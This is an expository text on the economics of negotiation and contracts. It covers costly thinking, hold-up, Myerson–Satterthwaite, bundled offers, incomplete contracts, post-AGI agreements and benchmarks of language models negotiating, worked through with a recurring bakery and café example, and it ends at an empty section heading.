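Parties can also think too much. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 2009) considers a buyer and a seller who start from a standard contract. They know that it might not suit the buyer, but not what might be wrong with it. Either can put effort into investigating before signing. If the contract turns out to be wrong after they sign, the buyer needs the seller's help to correct it, and the seller can charge for that help, which economists call a *hold-up*.

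Suppose the café orders bread on standard terms. The right bread is worth 100 to the café and costs the bakery 40 to supply. The standard order has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that lowers its value to 70. The bakery could correct the flaw later at no cost, but the two would bargain over the 30 in restored value, and the café would pay 15 extra. Both sides foresee this, so if nobody investigates, they set the price at 67 instead of 70. Each then gains 30 on average.

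Now suppose a consultant would find any flaw for a fee of 2, and the bakery can't see whether the café has hired one. If there is a flaw, the consultant's advice lets the café order the right bread for 70 and gain 30. Without the consultant, it would pay 67 and then another 15, and gain 18. A 20% chance of saving 12 is worth 2.4, which is more than the fee, so the café hires the consultant.

The bakery can also work out that a café still asking for the standard order has checked it, so it no longer offers a discount. At a price of 70, the café gains 28 after paying the fee. Without the consultant it would gain only 27 on average, so it keeps paying, although it would have gained 30 if it could have proved that it had not checked the order. The consultant adds nothing to the total gain, because the bakery could have corrected the flaw for free.

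Two obvious remedies have limits. The café could offer to pay less if a flaw appears, but the parties can't describe the flaw in advance. Once someone describes it, everybody knows which order is right, so a party in Tirole's model can't charge merely for having thought of a better design. Tirole bases this assumption on Kenneth Arrow's work on the difficulty of selling secrets. The contract could also cap what the bakery may charge for later corrections, but the bakery would then have less reason to look for solutions or to invest in improving the product.

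Investigation is more useful if late corrections are expensive. If correcting the flaw later cost 10, the consultant would save the parties 2 on average. The café would pay up to 3.4, however, even if the bakery didn't expect it to investigate. Let ρ be the probability of a flaw, b the probability that the buyer finds an existing flaw, Δ the loss it causes and a the cost of correcting it later. Tirole shows that the buyer investigates too much when

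a < Δ(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρb).

If a is close to Δ, the seller would gain little from a hold-up. Investigating then mainly helps avoid a cost that both parties would share, and the buyer investigates too little, as in the example with the architect.

The bakery has little reason to mention the flaw. If correction were free and there were no consultant, a bakery that knew of the flaw would gain 42 by staying silent but only 30 by speaking up. This is another case where a party gains by hiding an option. Tirole concludes that each party tends to look for problems that would hurt it, or for benefits to the other party that would justify better terms for itself.

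Competition between bakeries would get the café a lower price but would not reduce its incentive to investigate, because the café would still depend on one bakery after signing. Repeated dealing can reduce that incentive. If the bakery valued the café's future business enough never to exploit a flaw, and corrections were free, the café would have no reason to investigate, and a less complete contract would be better for both.

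Tirole cites the negotiations over a public-private partnership for the London Underground as evidence that such costs can be large. These negotiations cost £180 million, not counting the bidders' own expenses. The figure doesn't separate spending that prevented expensive mistakes from spending that only protected one side against the other.

### Leaving decisions for later

The parties can save effort by signing a contract that leaves some decisions open and names who will make them. *Satisficing Contracts* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studies this option in a model where thinking takes time. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling for something good enough. In an example from Bolton's summary, two agents invest in a partnership or a new venture. They agree on an initial plan and on how to share the proceeds, but working out the best decision for every later situation would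 take effort.

Suppose the counter in the café would earn 10 a month. Deciding now what to do if customers stay away in winter would delay the opening by a month and cost 10. The parties could instead open now and, if the winter is bad, close for a month to think. If the chance of a bad winter is 20%, waiting would cost 2 on average. The bakery may still insist on settling the matter first, because it fears that the café will make a rash decision in winter. If the contract gives the bakery the right to make that decision, it can sign now and leave the thinking until a bad winter comes. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud find that such *control rights* make the party that holds them less inclined to prolong the negotiations.

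The impatient party may therefore give control to the more cautious one to start sooner. According to Tirole, this happens in an earlier version of Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's model, in which the impatient party can't pay the other to hurry. He adds that in both their work and his, parties who pursue their own interests may settle too much in advance.

### When computation becomes cheaper

Cheaper computation helps most when cost had prevented a useful joint search. If the architect's fee falls from 30 to 20, one of the parties has a reason to pay it, and together they gain 30 from the counter. Cheaper computation also helps when it prevents mistaken offers that would have made deals fail, or errors that would be expensive to correct later.

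Cheaper investigation can reduce the parties' total gain when its main use is to change how they divide that gain. In the bread example with free corrections, the café would not hire a consultant who charged 4, and the parties would gain 60 in total. If the consultant charged 2, the café would hire them and the total would fall to 58. At a fee of 0.1, the total would be 59.9. The waste is greatest when the fee is just low enough to make investigating worthwhile.

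Studying the other side's problem can change how the total is divided even when it wastes nothing. In the delivery example, suppose the bakery had a third hour, and neither the joint plan nor the café's plan could improve any further. The bakery could then finish the joint plan and also study the café's problem. In the case with a one-quarter chance, the total would return to 21, but the café would still get 10 on average, instead of the 12 it would have got if the bakery had not studied its problem.

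A buyer that can investigate easily may also suffer from its reputation. Tirole shows that when late corrections are costly, a more capable buyer is a better partner for the seller because they will need fewer corrections. But the seller also gives such a buyer a smaller discount, so the buyer would like to hide its ability. If the buyer has little bargaining power, no equilibrium exists in which the seller can predict how much the buyer has investigated. The seller then sometimes asks for more than the buyer will pay, and the talks fail even though both would have gained from a deal.

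## Private information in deals with many parts

Talks can also fail when each side already knows its own values. The café knows what a cake is worth to it, the bakery knows what the cake costs to bake, and each can gain by misleading the other. When they bargain over one item, this incentive to mislead usually makes them miss some worthwhile trades. A contract with many clauses gives them more to hide but can also make an efficient deal easier to reach.

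### One item

Suppose the bakery could bake one wedding cake for the café. The bakery's cost c and the café's value v can each be any amount from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and each party knows only its own number. They should trade whenever v is greater than c. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can guarantee this without an outside subsidy.

Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, derive the theorem by calculating the subsidy needed to keep both parties honest. A procedure can make them honest by giving each of them the whole gain. Whenever the reported v exceeds the reported c, the café pays c and the bakery receives v. The café's report then affects whether it gets the cake but not what it pays, so it has no reason to lie, and neither does the bakery. But someone has to cover the difference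 between v and c, which averages 16.7 per negotiation. The parties cannot cover it with an entry fee, because a café with a value of 0 expects no gain and would refuse any fee, as would a bakery with a cost of 100. Any other procedure that leads to the same trades and keeps the parties honest gives them the same expected payoffs apart from a fixed fee, so it has the same deficit.

Haggling over many rounds does not help, because delay also counts as a loss in the theorem. The theorem requires the two values to be independent and to come from continuous ranges. The parties must care only about their average gains and be unsure whether a trade is worthwhile. If everybody knew that the cake never cost more than 40 and was always worth at least 50, they could trade at 45 every time.

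In the cake example, the best any procedure can do is complete the trades with a gain above 25. In 1983, Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple procedure that does this. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the café's price is at least as high as the bakery's, they trade at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, a bakery with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 25 and a café with value v offers 2v/3 + 8.3. If the cost is 40 and the value is 60, the bakery asks for 51.7 and the café offers 48.3, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 20. If the value is 70 instead, the café offers 55 and they trade at 53.3.

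To find how much they lose overall, measure money in hundreds, so that the gain g = v − c is at most 1. A positive gain of size g has probability density 1 − g, so the possible gains average

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6.

Integrating from 1/4 instead of 0 gives a gain of 9/64 from completed trades. The parties therefore realise 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. In 7 out of 32 negotiations, the possible gain is less than 1/4, and the parties have to walk away even though their offers have revealed that both could benefit. If they expected to keep negotiating after that, they would make different offers to begin with.

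The loss can be much larger when one side's information also affects what the item is worth to the other. Suppose only the seller of a used oven knows its quality, and the oven is worth s to the seller and 1.5s to the buyer, with s equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. At a price of 60, only sellers with s below 60 would sell, so the oven would be worth only 45 to the buyer on average. At any other price, the buyer would also pay more than the oven is worth to them on average. Ausubel and colleagues show that no procedure leads to any trade here, although every trade would be worthwhile.

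### Limiting what each party can claim

When there are several decisions, a party can show how much it cares about one by giving way on another. Suppose the bakery and the café disagree about the delivery day and the payment terms. For each party, winning one of these points is worth 2 and winning the other is worth 1, and only that party knows which matters more. If they settled each point separately by asking how much it mattered, both would always answer 2. They would have to toss a coin for each point, and each party would gain an average of 1.5 in total.

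Now suppose each party may claim a 2 on only one point. If they choose different points, each wins the one it chose. If they choose the same point, they toss a coin for both points. If the other party is honest and equally likely to choose either point, an honest party gains 1.75 on average and a dishonest one gains 1.25.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) extends this idea to any decision the parties face many times. Each party reports its preferences on every copy of the problem, and must report each possible preference as often as it would occur on average. In one example, a seller's cost is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer's value is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With 100 such goods, the seller must report each cost exactly 20 times. The parties then trade every good whose reported value exceeds its reported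 cost, at a price equal to the average of the two.

Under these limits, a seller can't claim a high cost for everything. A seller who overstates the cost of one good must understate the cost of another, and so risks losing a profitable sale and making an unprofitable one. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the seller doesn't benefit from such swaps as long as the rule for turning reports into decisions is efficient on average. Even an honest party must misreport a little to stay within the limits. If each of 100 decisions is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2 to a party, the party must misreport about four of them on average. With 10,000 decisions, it must misreport about 40, or 0.4%.

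As the number of decisions grows, every equilibrium approaches the efficient result. A party that is as honest as the limits allow gets close to its intended payoff whatever the other does. The method does not need payments. *A note on linked bargaining* refines it for trade between a buyer and a seller so that the loss shrinks exponentially with the number of goods. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found that one bound in the original article was too tight, but the main theorem holds with a looser one.

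The method is hard to use in an ordinary negotiation because somebody has to know how often each preference occurs and enforce the limits. The decisions must also be independent copies of one problem, with no effect on each other's value. A hundred sacks of flour might meet this condition, unlike a hundred different clauses in a supply contract.

### Bargaining over a known total

*Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) shows that parties can sometimes do without such a designer. It studies parties who know the largest possible surplus but not which deal would produce it. The earlier *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) gives an example in which Alice owns four rugs that Bob might buy.

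| Alice's value | Bob's value | Gain if Bob buys the rug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | None |
| 8 | 10 | 2 |

Alice and Bob both know that each of these four combinations occurs once, so they know the largest surplus is 14. Alice also knows which two rugs are worth 8 to her, but not which of them Bob would value at 10. Bob is equally unsure about Alice's values.

Bob and the seller take turns making offers. Each offer lists a price for every group of rugs that Bob might buy. The other party can choose one group at the listed price, or refuse and make a new list one period later.

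Suppose Alice wants to gain 7. She sets the price of every group at its value to her plus 7. The two rugs that are worthless to her plus one of the others then cost 15. If the third rug is the one that Bob values at 10, the group is worth 22 to him and he gains 7. With any other third rug, the group is worth only 14 to him and he would lose 1. In general, Bob's gain from a group equals its total surplus minus 7, so he does best by choosing the group with the largest surplus, and Alice doesn't need to know which rugs he likes.

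In *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal*, Sonnenschein, Jackson and colleagues (2018) call this a share-demanding offer. It reduces the negotiation to dividing 14, which is Rubinstein's problem from the first section. Let δ again be the discount factor, and let m be the least that a proposer gets in any equilibrium.

1. If Bob proposes, Alice can refuse and get at least δm by proposing next, so Bob gets at most 14 − δm.
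2. If Alice proposes and Bob refuses, he therefore gets at most δ(14 − δm). He will accept any share-demanding offer that leaves him more than that.
3. Alice can therefore secure almost 14 − δ(14 − δm), so m cannot be less than this. Rearranging gives m ≥ 14/(1 + δ).
4. The same is true when Bob proposes. If he refuses Alice's offer, he can thus get at least 14δ/(1 + δ).

The two minimum shares add up to 14. With δ = 0.9, they are about 7.37 for Alice and 6.63 for Bob. Any delay or wrongly chosen group would leave less than 14 to divide, so no equilibrium can include either.

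The argument fails if the parties must price each rug separately. To sell the right three rugs at once, Alice would have to charge no more than 2 for each of the rugs that are worthless to her, because she doesn't know which one Bob values at 10. She would gain at most 2 on each of the three, or 6 in total. She does better by charging more at first, selling the rug Bob values highly, and later lowering the price of the other. Jackson and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is inefficient when the rugs are priced separately.

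They suggest that their theory may help explain why strikes are rare. According to figures they take from John Kennan, no more than half of one percent of working days in the United States were lost to strikes in any year from 1948 to 2005. An employer and a union may know roughly what they can gain together without knowing which health plan or shift pattern would achieve it. The figures fit this account, but they would also fit if the two sides knew each other's preferences well.

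Having many items can make the total surplus predictable. If each rug's two values are independent and every combination is equally likely, the surplus averages 3.5 per rug. For 100 rugs, the total averages 350 with a standard deviation of 38, or 11%. For 10,000 rugs, the standard deviation is about 1% of the total. But even slight uncertainty about the total creates new equilibria in which a party draws extreme conclusions from an unexpected offer. Jackson and colleagues rule these out by assuming that the parties occasionally make small mistakes, so an unexpected offer may just be a mistake.

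A list of prices for every possible group of rugs chosen from 100 would have more than 10^30 entries. Alice can convey the same offer with 101 numbers by stating her value for each rug and the gain she wants. This shortcut depends on her values being additive, so it doesn't contradict Nisan and Segal's theorem, which applies to values that follow no pattern.

### Bundles in the laboratory

Jackson and colleagues also tested the theory in controlled experiments, and report that efficient trade is possible despite substantial private information. Their participants could work out the total surplus from the distribution of values and costs. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2024), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, separated the effect of knowing the total surplus from the effect of being able to make offers on bundles. Pairs of participants bargained by computer over three items and could make, accept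 or reject offers at any time. On average, half the items were worth trading. Some pairs knew neither the total surplus nor which items to trade, some knew only the total, and some knew both. In each case, some pairs could price bundles and others had to price items separately.

The results mostly support the theory. When participants could offer bundles, knowing only the total led to nearly the same outcomes as knowing everything. When they couldn't, it led to nearly the same outcomes as knowing nothing, though with somewhat fewer agreements.

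More information also had a drawback that the theory does not predict. It led to more agreements when the surplus was small, but when the surplus was large, participants took more risks by holding out and disagreed about whether an equal split was fair. Bochet and colleagues estimate that these attitudes to risk and fairness, rather than hidden values, were the main obstacle to efficiency among participants who knew everything, or who knew the total and could offer bundles.

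Participants tended to start with single items and move to bundles later. Bochet and colleagues warn that settling an easy issue early can make it harder to negotiate the remaining issues together. In the most common pattern, the two sides took turns without being told to, and each new offer fell halfway between the previous two offers.

### Agreeing to an inefficient outcome

Bundling does not always remove the loss. In *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992) study divisible goods when nobody can verify the parties' reported preferences. They show that the best contract may have to give the parties an allocation that both would want to change.

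Suppose the bakery and the café share an oven and a van for 30 days and cannot pay each other. The café is equally likely to have a busy month or a quiet one, and only the café will find out which. They sign a contract beforehand and want it to produce the highest total value on average.

| | Value of a day with the oven | Value of a day with the van |
|---|---|---|
| Café in a busy month | 10 | 12 |
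| Café in a quiet month | 1 | 3 |
| Bakery | 4 | 4 |

Ideally, the café would get everything in a busy month and nothing in a quiet one, but then it would always claim to be busy. The best contract that keeps the café honest gives it 30 oven days and 20 van days if it reports a busy month, and 30 van days if it reports a quiet one. In a quiet month, both options are worth 90 to the café, so it has no reason to lie.

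After the café reports a busy month, both parties would like to swap. If the café gave up 11 oven days for the remaining 10 van days, it would gain 10 and the bakery would gain 4. But a café that expected this swap would lie in a quiet month, because the 19 oven days and 30 van days it would end up with are worth 109 to it then. Withholding van days deters lying with a smaller loss to the total than withholding oven days would. Withholding 10 van days reduces a liar's payoff by 30 and the total in a busy month by 80. To reduce a liar's payoff by as much using oven days, the contract would have to withhold all 30, which would reduce the total by 180.

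If the parties cannot stop themselves from renegotiating, their best option is to let the café have everything in both kinds of month, which lowers the average total from 395 to 390. Pratt and Zeckhauser conclude that parties need binding commitments not to renegotiate, much as the parties in the cake example had to walk away from small gains.

This is consistent with the result about rugs, because Alice and Bob could pay each other and knew the total surplus. The bakery and the café have no money to exchange, and their largest possible total depends on whether the month is busy (660) or quiet (240).

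### Who owns the parts

With only two items, the parties cannot infer the total from averages. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study when two parties can still trade two different assets efficiently if they can pay each other but receive no outside money. They find that this depends on who owns the assets at the start and whether the assets are worth more together or apart.

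| | Assets worth more together | Assets worth less together |
|---|---|---|
| One party owns both | Impossible | Possible in some cases |
| Each party owns one | Possible in some cases | Impossible |

Suppose the bakery and the café own neighbouring shops. A single shop is worth at most 20 to either party. The pair is worth between 60 and 80 to each, with every amount equally likely, and each party knows only its own value. Each can bid for the pair, and the higher bidder takes both shops and pays half of its bid to the other party. In equilibrium, the party with the higher value bids more and so gets the shops. Nobody bids less than 60, so the loser receives at least 30 for a shop worth at most 20. If the bakery owned both shops from the start, the pair would be like a single item and the 1983 theorem would apply.

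When one party owns two assets that are worth less together than apart, an efficient trade often splits them. Such a trade can succeed when the owner would be better off without one of the assets, such as a patent whose fees exceed the value it adds. Combining two issues in one negotiation therefore does not guarantee efficiency.

### Whether the parties can know the total

In an open-ended space, nobody can calculate the largest surplus, because it may come from a deal that no one has thought of. Estimating it with the law of large numbers requires a list of items and some idea of how their values vary. Neither party can include a counter inside the café in an estimate of the total until someone suggests it. The economist Marcin Pęski notes that uncertainty about preferences typically hides the size of the surplus, though bargaining may also reveal deals that the parties did not expect.

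The bakery can still use a share-demanding offer by announcing that it will accept any contract that gives it a gain of 7. The café then keeps any further gain it can create, so it has a strong reason to look for new ideas. However, the bakery must be able to work out how much it would gain from each contract the café suggests, which may take a lot of effort.

The difficulty is deciding how much to ask for. Suppose the best available deal has a surplus of either 10 or 30, with equal probability, and only the café knows which. The bakery can make one final demand. Asking for 10 always succeeds, while asking for 30 succeeds half the time and earns 15 on average. The bakery therefore asks for 30, and the two businesses fail to reach a deal when the surplus is only 10. Private information about the total surplus thus has much the same effect as private information about a single item.

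Experience can narrow the uncertainty. Bochet and colleagues give the example of a university dean and a prospective professor, who usually have a similar idea of what the appointment is worth but don't know which mix of salary, teaching and benefits would suit them both. The bakery and the café may be in a similar position when they renew a contract for the fifth time, but probably not when they sign their first.

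### Language models and a Bayesian benchmark

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how well language models bargain when one side has private information. A buyer who knows the demand for a product negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who does not. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and compared the models with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a form of Nash equilibrium in which each side also updates its beliefs by the rules of probability.

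The models agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and obtained 95.4% of the largest possible surplus before accounting for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. This delay reduced the surplus by 21% to 34% of the largest possible amount, depending on how patient the parties were. Liang and Xu treat the cost of delay as a stress test rather than an estimate for real firms, so the number of rounds is firmer evidence than the size of the loss.

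In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest but wasted less of the surplus, before accounting for delay.

More capable models did not always get a larger share of the surplus. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to the other companies' strongest models. The patience that the prompts assigned to each side affected shares more than any difference between models, and accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain. A firm could therefore instruct its agent to bargain as if the firm were more patient than it is.

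These negotiations tested reasoning about hidden information but not the search for a good deal among many. The contract had only two terms, and the prompts supplied the profit formulas and the probabilities of high and low demand, so the models did not have to discover options or estimate what a new clause would be worth.

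## Contracts in natural language and the gaps they leave

Most deals in the earlier examples fix each party's duties in advance. A contract in ordinary language can also make those duties depend on what happens, with clauses such as "if the price of flour doubles, the café pays 10% more". Economists call such a contract *contingent*. If the bakery and the café can choose any of four deals for each of ten situations, they have 4^10 possible contracts, more than a million. They can also name situations that nobody had put on a list of issues.

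### What an "if" can add

Suppose hot and cool summers are equally likely. The café earns more in a hot summer, when it sells iced drinks, and the bakery earns more in a cool one. Each party's utility is the square root of its income, so each extra unit of income matters less than the one before. The two businesses consider a clause requiring whoever earns more to pay the other 37.5.

| | Income in a hot summer | Income in a cool summer | Average utility |
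|---|---|---|---|
| Café without the clause | 100 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Bakery without the clause | 25 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Either party with the clause | 62.5 | 62.5 | 7.91 |

Without the clause, each party's prospects are as good as a guaranteed income of 56.25, whereas the clause guarantees each of them 62.5. No fixed payment could benefit both parties, because whatever one received the other would lose, and tossing a coin to decide who pays would only add risk. The clause benefits both parties only while neither knows the weather, because the café has no reason to sign once a hot summer has begun.

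Two parties can also gain from a contract that depends on an event affecting both alike, if one of them minds risk less. Suppose both earn 100 in a good year and 10 in a bad one. The café cares only about its average income, while the bakery's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its income. If the bakery pays the café 30 in a good year and receives 8 in a bad one, the café's average income rises from 55 to 66. The bakery's average income falls to 44, but it values its new income as much as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6.

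### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be stronger

The figures in both examples come from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) by the research organisation Forethought, which is about deals concerning the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its main case is an agreement between the United States and China before an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems greatly speed up progress in AI.

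Forethought assumes that without a deal, one of the two will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side's utility is again the base-10 logarithm of its resources. At even odds, each has an average utility of (4 + 0)/2 = 2, the same as it would get from a guaranteed 100 units. Both would therefore much prefer 5,000 units each.

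If p is the probability that the United States would win, the race is worth as much as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units to the United States and 10^(4(1 − p)) units to China. The gain from a deal is what remains after giving both sides those amounts:

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| Chance that the United States would win | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
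| 99% | 879 |

On average, waiting reduces this gain. Suppose the odds are even today and next month's news will move them to 90% in favour of one side or the other. Either way, the gain will fall from 9,800 to 6,016. If one side is already ahead, it may want to wait for a stronger position, but the other side can offer it a larger share for signing now.

These figures depend heavily on the logarithm. If both sides valued resources in proportion to their quantity, the race would be worth about 5,000 units to each at even odds, and sharing would gain them nothing.

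The biggest practical objection is that the deal becomes unattractive to the stronger side once it knows it is stronger. No court can force a great power to share, and sanctions matter little to a state that can take nearly everything. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step, so each can always retaliate against small breaches. They could also build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their builders, or set up a joint force to do so. These arrangements would be new and hard to inspect. A deal with an expiry date would be less risky to sign, but the parties might spend its last years competing for a better position in the next negotiation.

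Agreements between individuals could rely on courts, but common-law courts generally don't enforce promises of income from contracts that don't exist yet. People may also sign before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold them almost immediately for very little. Forethought proposes safeguards such as tests of understanding, rules for cancelling unwise deals, and a cap of perhaps 10% on the share of future resources anyone may commit. It considers power-sharing deals between states the most promising kind of early agreement but the hardest to achieve.

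Some deals depend on conditions that are hard to put into words. For example, one person might agree to pay another if it turns out that there are moral facts. They would have to agree on which future AI system will decide the matter, exactly what question it will be asked, when it will be asked, and which fairness tests it must pass first. Forethought notes that settling these terms becomes a negotiation of its own.

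### Why gaps remain

A contract is *incomplete* if it does not specify what the parties must do in every possible situation. Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the situation, or because thinking it through took too much effort. Others exist because there are too many situations to write down. Thirty circumstances that may or may not arise, such as a strike, a flood or a broken oven, can combine in more than a billion ways.

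A clause is also of little use if a court cannot tell whether its condition has been met. Hart and Moore (1988) point out in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that parties may be unable to describe a situation in enough detail for an outsider to verify later that it occurred. The bakery and the café may both recognise "an unusually slow month" but be unable to prove it to a judge. According to *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, parties therefore often write a simple contract, plan to renegotiate it once they know more, and rely on reputation and repeated dealings to keep each other honest.

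Planning to renegotiate can be expensive if somebody has to invest first. Suppose the café will need a special cake for next year's festival. Only one of n possible designs will suit the occasion, and nobody will know which until next year. The right cake will be worth 100 to the café and cost the bakery 60 to make. If the bakery spends 25 on training now, the cost will fall to 20, so the training is worthwhile.

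Without a contract, the parties will bargain next year and split the gain equally. Training would raise that gain from 40 to 80, but the bakery would receive only half of the increase, or 20. Training would cost 25, so the bakery will not pay for it.

If there were only one possible design, a contract with a fixed price of 80 would solve the problem, because the bakery would keep the whole saving of 40. With n designs, the contract can still name one of them. With probability 1/n it will be the right one, and the bakery will keep all 40. Otherwise the parties will renegotiate and split the saving. The training is therefore worth

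40/n + 20(1 − 1/n) = 20 + 20/n

to the bakery on average. This is 30 with two designs and 26.7 with three, but only 24 with five, so the bakery no longer trains. With a hundred designs it is 20.2, hardly more than without a contract.

If the contract instead let one party choose the design next year, the two would still end up bargaining over the right cake and splitting the saving. A bakery with the right to choose could threaten to deliver a cheap, useless cake unless the café paid more, while a café with that right could demand an extravagant cake and charge the bakery for dropping the demand.

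In the model in Segal's (1999) *Complexity and Renegotiation*, only one of n future trades will turn out to be efficient, and the parties cannot prevent themselves from renegotiating. Segal proved that, as n grows, the best long-term contract achieves no more than waiting to contract until the parties know which trade is efficient. This holds even for contracts whose terms depend on what the parties report later. If trades are also costly to describe, the result extends to a wider range of situations.

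### Contracts about payoffs

Segal's result depends on the parties being able to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, describe a simple contract that works when they cannot. Next year the bakery would propose a design, and the café would either buy that cake at a fixed price, say 99, or get nothing. The café would refuse a useless cake and accept the right one. The bakery would keep the whole saving from its training, and could pay the café its share of the gain when they sign. But if the parties could renegotiate, the café would refuse even the right cake, because bargaining afresh would give it half of 80 instead of 1.

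Maskin and Tirole question whether an inability to describe the future makes contracts incomplete at all. Parties ultimately care only about payoffs. If the bakery and the café can attach probabilities to what next year's cakes will be worth and cost, they can sign a contract that specifies payoffs and fill in the designs later. The remaining problem is that either could lie about values that a court cannot see. In the model, both parties will know the true values by then, so each can challenge the other's lies:

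1. The café announces which designs are possible, what each is worth to it and what each costs the bakery. The contract turns these announcements into a design and a price.
2. The bakery accepts or challenges. If it challenges, the café must pay it a large penalty.
3. Suppose the café said the right cake was worth 70 to it, when the true figure is 100. The bakery offers it a choice between the cake for free and 80 in cash. A truthful café would take the cash, while this one prefers the cake and so exposes its lie.
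4. If the café takes the cash, the challenge has failed, and the bakery pays twice the penalty to a third party.

Similar tests deter lies about the bakery's costs. The model assumes that a court can check whether a design is possible. If the penalties are large enough, nobody lies, so nobody pays them. The parties can also skip most of the procedure. The café can propose a design and a price, and the bakery accepts because it would gain nothing by insisting on the remaining steps. The parties then have to describe only one deal, however many are possible.

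The method cannot recover every kind of information. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a widget is blue if the worker makes an effort and red if not, and nobody cares about the colour. Parties who foresaw the colours could agree to pay only for blue. If they did not foresee them, no later procedure can get them to reveal the colour, because it no longer affects what anyone wants. They have to base the pay on quality, which depends partly on luck, so the worker bears a risk that a contract based on colour would have removed.

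A bigger difficulty in an open-ended space is that the parties need probabilities for the payoffs of deals they cannot describe. Maskin and Tirole reply that economists who study incomplete contracts already assume that parties have these probabilities when they suppose that parties invest sensibly. They argue that the models are inconsistent, but they accept that the cost of writing contracts matters in practice.

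Renegotiation threatens this method too. If a challenge failed, the bakery and the café would cancel the contract and share the money rather than let the bakery pay it to a third party. The café might then gain by making a justified challenge fail. The first of Maskin and Tirole's two answers is that rational parties should be able to rule out renegotiation. They could register the contract publicly and add a clause that lets either party collect a large fine from the other by revealing a second contract. If they then signed a second contract, they would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a strong reason to reveal it.

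Their second answer is a random fine that stays between the two parties. Suppose that when a challenge fails, the bakery and the café toss a fair coin for a very large sum, and that the bakery is averse to risk but the café is not. The café values the toss at zero, so it has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. The bakery would be much worse off if it made a false challenge, because it would have to face the toss. Maskin and Tirole show that such fines restore efficient contracts in models like Segal's if the parties are even slightly averse to risk. However, they assume that payments have no upper limit, and a small bakery could not pay such a large sum.

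*Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* is another reply to Segal. Its contract lets one party set the terms of trade and gives the other a permanent option to trade on those terms. If renegotiation is a bargaining game with no last round, this contract gives the game several equilibria, and which one the parties play can depend on whether they invested. An efficient equilibrium then generally exists, although the parties may not play it.

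### A contract's value depends on how the parties carry it out

Negotiating programs usually receive a formula for what each deal is worth. A contract written in ordinary language comes with no such formula, so a party has to work out what both sides would do under it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use a suite called ContractSim to test whether language models can do this.

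They treat a contract as a constraint on the parties' *joint policy*, a plan for what each will do in every situation it may observe. Let C equal 1 if the course of events satisfies the contract and 0 if not. A joint policy π complies with the contract if

P(C = 1 | π) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the risk of failure that the parties tolerate. Sajja and colleagues set it at 5%. The constraint may leave several policies open, in which case the contract is silent on some choices, or it may be impossible to satisfy in some situations.

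Conditions can make a contract easier to keep. Suppose the bakery must deliver in five separate weeks and has a 98% chance of managing it each time. Its chance of keeping the whole contract is 0.98^5, or about 90%, which is too low. If a clause letting it substitute an equivalent cake raises the weekly chance to 99%, the overall chance rises to just over 95%, and the contract passes.

In ContractSim's main setting, a customer with $200 orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The contract runs for 11 weeks, alternating between payment and production. The caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes, and only the caterer knows how likely it is that prices will change, deliveries will fall short or ingredients will spoil. Six versions of the setting vary this uncertainty, the caterer's starting capital and the value of the food to the customer. The parties exchange messages for up to 50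 rounds. If they agree, a language model translates their contract into prices, schedules and any of four conditional clauses. These clauses allow substitutes, deduct payment for missing items, carry a shortfall forward or end the arrangement after a breach.

Sajja and colleagues compare the models with several programmed strategies. For carrying out a contract they use three:

- A *rational complier* earns as much as it can without breaking the contract.
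- A *rational exploiter* does whatever pays best against a complier. In this game a caterer that has no conscience simply takes the money and delivers nothing.
- A *rational conditional complier* keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops cooperating.

A contract's value to a party is that party's average payoff when both parties are conditional compliers. One benchmark for negotiation is the set of Pareto-optimal contracts that two honest parties could find if they shared all their information. Another is a simple program that keeps its information private, lowers its target as the deadline approaches, and makes small random changes to the other side's last offer.

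### What the models agreed to

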